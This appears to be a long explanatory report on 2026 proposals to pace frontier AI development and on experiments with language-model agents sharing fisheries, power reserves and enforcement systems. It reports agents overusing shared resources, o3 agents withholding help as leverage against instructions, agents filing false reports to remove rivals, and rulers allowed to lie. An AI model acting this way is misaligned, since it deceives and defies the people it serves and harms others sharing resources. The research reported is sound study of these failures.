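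Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

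| Proposal | What it would limit | Measure | Who checks | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Nothing yet | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's September plan | Rate of progress, first in democracies | Still to be agreed | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report incidents |
| Anthropic's own wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic, with METR staff inside | No legal penalty |
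| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer | Public agencies or licensed outsiders | They could block training or deployment |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI surpasses people | Perplexity and other tests | Not named | Not named |

The proposed law is the only one of these with a penalty, and Congress would have to pass it. The length of the wait is easy to check, but someone would have to decide which new models were capable enough to trigger it. Both November proposals therefore need some way to measure capability.

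### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a measure on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Suppose it reads N tokens of text that it didn't see in training, and gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Its log-perplexity is

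−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which is like choosing among 2.7 tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, or about 2.2 tokens, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

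Perplexity is an attractive measure because new abilities have tended to follow improvements in it, though nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A limit on perplexity could make developers stop and prepare before they reached that range, whereas tests for particular dangers can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

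Perplexity may also be a better basis for limits than computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on the amount of computing power would not cover.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes several weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed. Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a small improvement could mean a large increase in ability.

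The second weakness is serious. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and OpenAI developed its reasoning models in between. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game and does not measure much of what makes models capable. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

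Kaplan is probably right that perplexity would fail as the only limit. Even so, two close rivals have now published figures that help each judge how far ahead the other is. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of disclosure, though it works only if the figures are true. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

### Rivals, investors and governments

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. OpenAI wrote that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

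Investors want new models, and Anthropic became answerable to many more of them when it listed on the stock market in November. Its shares fell below their initial price of $83 in the last full week of the month, but they were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors will punish a delay of this size. OpenAI postponed its own listing while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

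An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, which exists partly to protect customers from such agreements. Amodei asked the US government for waivers. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for a waiver before starting work on safety. Companies can probably give evaluators access and publish measurements without a waiver, but an agreement on how fast to develop AI is much closer to what the law forbids.

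In September, President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence did, however, advocate steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Altman says that AI developers agreed under it to establish safety standards and best practices, though such an agreement falls far short of limiting the speed of development.

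The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to preserve American dominance, with some justification. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it so that it can't overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

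### Protecting incumbents, or losing the lead

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set standards for everyone under an antitrust waiver. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the regulator. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

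The speed limits themselves would probably weaken the leaders' position, because both Amodei's wait and OpenAI's thresholds would first restrain whoever was ahead and give followers time to catch up. The critics have a stronger case against expensive tests and audits, which are harder for small companies to afford, and against letting the largest companies write the rules.

Others think slowing down is the greater danger. If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, a less cautious power could take the lead. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a complete pause. Delay would also lead to more deaths if he is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

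The US lead over China limits how much time an American law could add for safety work. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, the waits for four to six generations of models would add a year for safety work but use up even a 12-month lead. Shorter delays would preserve more of the lead but add less time. Amodei proposes extending the lead with chip controls and better protection against the theft of models. But a longer lead gives China less reason to join the global agreement he also wants.

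Häggström would accept losing the lead. He compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing down a little when the only safe choice is to stop. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. But Häggström also wants the company that stops to raise the alarm, and the model doesn't include the effect this might have on governments.

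### What could hold states to a deal

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, and the one after that would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The hardest would limit the overall rate of progress or pause it. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

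Missiles are easier to count, however. Satellites can photograph launch sites, but they can't show whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one. METR's staff can check this at Anthropic because they work inside the company, but the United States and China seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors such access. Large data centres are easier to find, but if training keeps getting more efficient, a state could build much stronger models without adding any visible buildings.

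A government also needs power over its own companies before it can promise other governments that those companies will slow down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three proposals before Congress that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but companies would have no binding federal safety standards to meet. None of them is law, and Trump would have to sign any that Congress passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

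On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Principles like these could help governments agree on what counts as a violation. A state that expected to gain by racing would need a stronger reason to comply, such as trade penalties like those that the treaty protecting the ozone layer set for countries that did not join.

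Threats could give states a reason to hold back where trust is lacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying.

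This kind of deterrence requires states to know roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is, though it doesn't require inspectors or a world government. A state that noticed a rival's progress too late could no longer deter it, and one that misread an ordinary training run could start a war. Fearon's two problems also apply here, since a state has reason to hide how advanced its AI is, and a rival that expects to lose the ability to sabotage it later has reason to attack now. Shared measurements and incident hotlines would make late detection and false alarms less likely, so deterrence would still need some of the cooperation it is meant to replace.

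## Language-model agents sharing a fishery and a power reserve

Researchers can repeat experiments on cooperation between language-model agents under different rules, which nobody can do with the AI companies' attempt to slow down in 2026. These agents are AI systems built on a language model that observe a situation and choose actions over many steps. In the experiments, several agents share a resource, and researchers measure how often they use it up. The results also matter in their own right, because such agents increasingly act for people who have never dealt with each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs competing to download AI training data have already knocked some small websites offline.

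### A lake with 100 tons of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known experiment of this kind. Five agents running on the same language model fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to take. The program carries out the five choices at once and reveals each agent's catch, which the agents then discuss in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. The game lasts at most twelve months, and the instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or restraint.

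If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100. The agents can do this every month and finish with 120 tons each. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they never catch anything again.

Suppose four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 30. That leaves 30 tons, which double to 60. If all five take only 2 tons the next month, the lake fills up again. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 32 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 12. But if all five take 10 tons in the second month, only 20 tons are left for the third, and they empty the lake when they try to take 10 tons each again.

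The lake can sustain two agents who each take 20 tons a month, as long as the other three take no more than about 3 tons each. If three agents each take 20 tons a month, the fish run out in the third month even if the other two catch nothing.

### Which models kept the lake

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two equivalent games, about a pasture and a polluted river, running each game five times per model. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for the full year in only 8 of its 15 runs. Most of the other models never managed it. All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

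Many of the failures seem to have come more from poor reasoning than from greed. When an agent had to choose a catch without any group discussion, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Discussion helped, because the agents usually agreed on a safe limit. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Ostrom reported that talking had a similar effect among people.

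The same study also tested how well GPT-4o agents coped with a defector. Four agents had three months to agree on how to share, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

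*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment, running each of the original models it tested three times. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake every time, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3, while the smaller models emptied it within a month or two. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught the full 120 tons each, but GPT-4o's were so cautious that they caught only 71.

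They then mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model whose agents tend to take 20 tons in the first month.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs lasting the full year | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | All | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | None | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | None | 1.3 |

One or two overfishers could reform, because the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit and the others accepted it. When there were three, they did too much damage in the first harvest, before any agent could speak. The number of overfishers doesn't explain everything, though, since a lake shared by four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

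The story in the prompt also affects the outcome. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but told the agents they were housemates who had to clear rubbish. Nearly every model, including GPT-4o-mini, then lasted the year.

Newer models do better overall, but unevenly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models on the same lake, with discussion and an added rule that each agent needs 7 tons a round to survive. Five agents need 35 tons, and the lake can supply 50. At least one agent survived all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, but all five did in only 52.5%. GPT-5.4 Mini agents took exactly 7 tons each and all survived in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents all survived in three runs out of five, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agents emptied the lake in every run, after fewer than three rounds on average.

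Mistral Large 3 preserved the lake in all five runs, but on average fewer than two of its five agents were alive at the end. A resource can therefore stay healthy while those who depend on it fare badly. Rehm also made the lake shrink to 65 tons over the first few rounds, so that all five agents could survive only by saving some of their early catch. They managed this in 5% of runs.

Agents can also cooperate without talking. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) raised the total gain of silent agents in GovSim from 207 to 400 by changing the prompt's instructions on how to reason. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a learning algorithm that picks one action for all the agents gets each of them the full 120 tons.

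### A power reserve that four agents run down

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared resource but no way to communicate. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user that has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Each user is therefore 2.75 kWh short, and together the four need 11 kWh a round from a shared reserve. The agents can reduce this need by cutting flexible use, and can put some of their daytime surplus into the reserve. The public grid covers whatever the reserve can't supply.

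The instructions tell each agent to keep its own electricity service going and to limit its use of the grid. They warn that heavy use can reduce what is available later, but don't tell the agents to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. An agent can see how full the reserve is, but not what the others have taken. It also doesn't know that the game lasts 24 rounds.

The reserve can hold up to K = 60 kWh. When it contains S, it renews itself each round by

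rS(1 − S/K),

where r sets the speed of renewal. Renewal is greatest when the reserve is half full, which is where it starts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed r so that this peak was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. At the two lower settings, demand outruns renewal.

At the lowest setting, the shortfall starts at only 1.83 kWh a round, less than 5% of what the four agents use at night. But the reserve renews more slowly as it shrinks. With 15 kWh left, it renews by only 6.9 kWh a round, so the shortfall has more than doubled. If every agent kept drawing its 2.75 kWh each round, the reserve would run out in the tenth round, even without the wear that heavy use causes.

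To measure the damage, they used a "reserve gap". If M is the level at which the reserve renews fastest, the gap is the average over all rounds of

max(0, M − S) / M,

where S is now what remains at the end of the night. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never closed below M, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was always empty. The table gives the average over ten runs.

| Peak renewal (demand is 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
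|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve when renewal could meet demand and ran it down when renewal couldn't. At the lowest setting, the reserve was nearly empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. This first happened between rounds 14 and 20 on average, depending on the model, so the agents must have held back or contributed something, but not enough. The same agents bore the consequences later, since more than 93% of their need for grid power came in the second half of the game. Slow renewal was only part of the cause, because the gaps were even larger when renewal was fast and demand rose with it.

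### Would patience have been enough?

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this loss. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how agents would act if each cared only about its own electricity service but planned ahead, valuing each round at a fraction γ of the one before. When γ is 0.95, service ten rounds away counts for about 60% as much as service now, and the selfish agents keep the reserve at every setting, as a planner acting for all four would. When γ is 0.90, such service counts for only about 35% as much, and the selfish agents run the reserve down. Their gaps at the two scarce settings are then 0.356 and 0.582, almost the same as Grok's.

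The agents therefore behaved like impatient optimisers, though this doesn't show that they were impatient. They might have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renews, or failed to anticipate one another. The calculation also covers only simple strategies, in which an agent requests and contributes the same fractions every round, and its equilibrium is only approximate.

Applying the result to much larger groups would also be risky, because even a patient agent in such a group would bear hardly any of the losses it causes.

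### Does greater ability help?

In GovSim, the models that reasoned better about the resource made it last longer. With the power reserve, letting the models reason for longer had mixed effects. At the lowest renewal setting, longer reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't improve the results of GPT or Grok.

Ability may also matter less when the difficulty is willingness to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model hold different pieces of information, and each needs four particular pieces to finish a task. Agents keep the pieces they send, and a public list shows who has what. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always requests what it needs and sends what others request completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

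Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents completed 79% as many, o3-mini's 50%, and o3's only 17%, although o3 is more capable than o3-mini. General ability barely predicted the result across eight models from 2025, but that is too few models to rule out a moderate relationship.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, o3's agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they understood the task. When the program made the requests and o3's agents only had to answer them, they reached 15%. In their private notes, the agents called information a "bargaining chip", and about 39% of the notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes contained nothing like this. Paying the sender a small bonus nearly tripled o3's output.

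This is good evidence that o3's agents withheld help, though some of the failure may come from how agents handle a large number of requests. Agents running on o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests for them, even though this should have made their work easier.

Models of similar size can also differ greatly when agents do have to give something up to help. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), teams using a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) succeeded 27% of the time, while teams using one with 27 billion succeeded less than 1%.

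Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that sophistication can even do harm. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that has room for only some of them, like cars heading for a charging station. If there is room for everyone who tries, those who try gain a point and those who hold back lose one. If there isn't, the scores are reversed. Johnson compared a very simple group with groups that combined different models, learned from experience or formed factions.

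When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest group overloaded the resource least. When there was room for more, the most sophisticated groups did best and almost never overloaded it. With room for only one agent, the group with all three features caused an overload in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for the simplest group. The sophisticated agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three, plus a loner. If all three agents in a bloc try to use the resource at once, they will overload it when it has room for two but not when it has room for four.

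This finding is narrower than the title suggests. Agents in the simplest group try at random, each with a probability equal to the share of agents there is room for. The designer has therefore already given them a good answer, while the other agents never learn the capacity. The models are also tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and only predict how many agents will try next. Outside code decides how they learn and form factions. Johnson cites a check by Mori and colleagues in which much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game. That check is more relevant to whether more capable models cooperate better, but it covers only one kind of game.

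### From four agents to hundreds

Asking a model for every move becomes expensive in a large group, so Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a computer program, which the owner could inspect before using it. They collected 9,216 strategies from three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini), asking for some that were selfish and some that served the group. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256. Each program's only input was how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

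In one game, players contribute to a public good, and the total doubles before everyone shares it equally. In another, at least half of the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, they harvest a resource that regrows.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users over 2,000 generations. Each user could see how well another user was doing and copy that user's choice of model and instructions. The table shows the final results, with total welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

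| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public-good game, a contributor gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also protect cooperation because some will, by chance, contain only group-minded agents. If half of the users have such agents, this will happen in one in 16 random groups of four, but almost never in a random group of 64. Those groups do well, and other users copy them.

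Users in this simulation can end up with selfish agents without becoming more selfish themselves, just by copying whatever seems to work, much as the scrupulous users of Hardin's commons abandon restraint when they see they are losing out. Real users might be slower to switch, because they may be loyal to a brand or care about more than their own payoff. The results also depend on how strongly success attracts imitators, although larger groups remained riskier in the variations Willis and colleagues tried.

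Good intentions weren't always enough either. When 64 of Gemini's group-minded strategies shared a resource, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare.

### Cheap models, copies and short games

Because of cost, both the power-reserve experiment and the study of large groups relied mainly on small models with little time to reason. Stronger models may do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did compared with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rehm's fishery.

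Most of the experiments also use copies of a single model. Copies may agree on a rule more easily because they reason alike, but without communication, reasoning alike can hurt. Yuan and colleagues gave pairs of identical agents a set of targets to divide between them, and the agents kept choosing the same target. Agents built by rival companies might avoid this problem but find it harder to agree. The fishery experiments included too few mixed groups to settle this.

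The prompts give the agents their goals, so the experiments show more about how agents pursue a goal than about what they would want on their own. This may not be a serious weakness, since owners will also give their agents goals. For example, a company could easily tell an agent to keep its own service running and say nothing about anyone else's.

The games are short, and most leave out things that help people cooperate, such as lasting reputations, penalties and leaders. Adding some of these can change the results a great deal. The owner of a real reserve could also intervene long before it was empty.

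### Intelligence trained alone

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that much more capable models are unlikely to solve these problems if developers build them in the usual way. They call this approach "solipsistic" because developers train a system as though it were the only agent in the world. It learns from fixed collections of text and fixed measures of success, which don't change in response to what it does. But once the system is in use, everyone else starts to adapt to it.

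In a hypothetical example, three restaurant-booking AIs in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Every system has done what its owner wanted, but hundreds of people can't get a table while fully booked restaurants are half empty.

In the standard mathematics of machine learning, the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, P(s′ | s, a), does not depend on the system's strategy. Other agents make this probability depend on the strategy, because they react to it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in its training data, the faster others change the behaviour that produced those patterns. A more capable system can exploit the patterns more thoroughly, so greater ability may make the problem worse.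 The researchers want developers to test AI against opponents that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design.

The experiments only partly support this argument. The o3 results show that a capable model can fail to cooperate even when instructed to. But GPT-4-turbo, which was not designed for sharing fisheries, sustained the fishery perfectly in the 2025 replication, and patient selfish agents would have preserved the power reserve. Training a system in isolation therefore doesn't rule out cooperation, at least among a few copies facing fixed rules. The argument is more convincing for agents with different owners, who can change their agents' instructions whenever a rival's agent starts to win.

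## Rules, leaders and punishment among language-model agents

The agents in the basic fishery can talk, but they have no binding rules, no leader and no way to punish anyone. Researchers have since given language-model agents each of these, usually one at a time. They have also tried the simpler approach of changing how each agent reasons about its own catch.

### What if everyone did the same?

An agent can decide how much to take by asking what would happen if everyone took the same amount. In GovSim's fishery, the lake empties if every agent catches 20 tons, and an agent that reasons this way picks 10. It never considers taking 20 while the others take 10, so it isn't tempted to overfish. Piatti and colleagues called this reasoning universalization, and *Kant-Q* notes that agents they prompted to use it did significantly better in GovSim.

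*Kant-Q* builds the same question into a learning algorithm that doesn't use language models. Each agent estimates the value of every possible catch, and updates an estimate only after a round in which all the agents chose that catch, so it learns what a catch is worth when everybody takes it. The method worked as well for 200 agents as for five, but only when they all explored with the same sequence of random choices, so that their catches always matched during training. When five agents explored independently, they all chose a given catch that none of them yet favoured only about once in a million rounds, and training lasted a million rounds. Their lake survived 5.4 months on average.

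Some tasks require agents to do different things. In Theory of Scene, Yuan and colleagues' method, each agent has a public label, such as A0 or A3. The agent works out from the situation how the whole team should divide the work, then takes the part that goes with its label. In GovSim, the resource lasted for 85% of the twelve rounds on average with this method, compared with 32% when each agent tried to predict what the others would do. Prediction did badly because an agent that expected the others to harvest heavily took this as a reason to harvest first.

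Both methods suit copies, because when everyone reasons alike, asking "What if everyone did this?" comes close to predicting what everyone will do. But copies can also make the same mistake at the same time. In games of up to 120 rounds, Yuan and colleagues' agents usually divided only the half of the pool that they could safely take. Then, in a single round, they would divide the whole pool and destroy it. Half of the pasture games had ended this way by round 12.

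Whether the reasoning works among different agents depends on how they differ. In a separate game, where two agents had to split some targets and meet at others, Theory of Scene succeeded in at least 98% of episodes even when the agents ran on different models. But both agents shared the goal of team success. Suppose instead that two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent facing a copy of itself is right to compare 3 with 1 and cooperate, but if its partner always defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

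### Paying to punish

Punishment makes defection less profitable, so it can work even if agents don't reason alike. But whoever punishes must give up some of their own payoff, and each agent would rather leave that to others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents would make this sacrifice, using a game that economists had earlier run with people.

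Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent joins either a group whose members can reward and punish one another or a group whose members can't. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grows by 60% before the members share it equally. In the group with sanctions, each agent has 20 more tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either gives another member one token or takes three from them. If everyone contributes fully and nobody uses sanctions, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40.

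| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Over 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

o1-mini mostly opted out of sanctions and free-rode. In one explanation, it wrote that without enforcement its best strategy was to contribute nothing. Another reasoning model, o1-preview, gave 5 tokens or fewer about half the time, though in only one run. But the paper's title overstates the result, since o3-mini with medium reasoning always accepted sanctions and never free-rode. All these models are now obsolete.

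The models that cooperated rarely punished anyone. People punished about five times for every three rewards, while GPT-4o used only rewards and Llama gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. It is therefore hard to tell whether the threat of punishment kept these groups cooperating or the models would have contributed anyway. The agents also got new names every round, so they couldn't build reputations or track repeat offenders.

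### False reports

A punishment system can do harm when defectors can use it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies this in a fishery with 4 to 20 agents and in two commercial settings where agents compete for customers or attention. Each setting has written rules, which in the fishery include fishing sustainably and reporting catches honestly. Any agent can report another for breaking a rule, and the penalty is removal from the game.

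Ye and Steinhardt built half of the agents to misbehave. They trained some on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code, and told others to win at all costs. Under the simplest system, a single report removes an agent. In the commercial settings, the agents trained on bad material reported innocent rivals, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the agents trained on bad material mostly told the truth, probably because removing a real overfisher leaves more fish for the rest. But the agents told to win filed so many false reports that most of the fishery's agents were gone within three rounds.

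Having a small AI model check each report helped. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing anyone who filed a false report, but this also punished honest mistakes. Their most reliable system gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is its number of valid reports, f its number of false ones, and k sets how harsh the system is. The system investigates an agent only when the reputations of those who reported it add up to at least 2/3, which is where a new agent starts. If k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. The rising penalty stops agents from hiding lies among true reports. After 50 of each, an agent's reputation would be about 0.01, whereas it would be about 0.5 if true and false reports counted equally.

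The table shows how well each system separated bad agents from good ones in the fishery. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| System | Bad agents trained on bad material | Told to win | Told to abuse the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Check the report first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
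| Reputation, equal weights | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Reputation, rising penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

Rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents remained in the game, not how many fish remained. Each system also needs someone with the power to expel a member, which is much easier to arrange on a company's platform than among great powers.

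### Electing a leader

A leader can help a group agree on a limit without forcing anyone to keep it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim's fishery. Four of the eight agents are neutral voters. The other four are candidates whose characters range from altruistic (putting the group first) to competitive (trying to do better than the others). Each round, the candidates publish plans and the voters elect a leader. The leader sees everyone's actual catch, reports to the group and opens the discussion, but every agent still chooses its own catch in private.

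On average across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long.

| Leader | Average rounds survived (out of 6) | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent, cares about the group | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections, but groups with a bad one did worse than groups with no leader at all. Elections were useful mainly for keeping bad leaders out, because voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group and often gave the competitive candidate no votes.

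Some of the improvement may have come from the candidates. The groups without leaders contained only neutral agents, while the groups with elections usually included candidates whose characters made them take less. In GPT-4o's mixed groups, the altruistic candidate and the one who cared about the group each took about 4.7 tons a round, although the lake could usually support 6.25 tons per agent.

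### A ruler who takes what is left

Elected leaders in that fishery can only persuade. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies rulers with more power over the resource. Four agents share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120, but the pool is lost if they leave less than $12. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

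When the agents are equals, they choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In one version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. Borah gave the rulers no particular personality or values, so that any change in behaviour would come from their power. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

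| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

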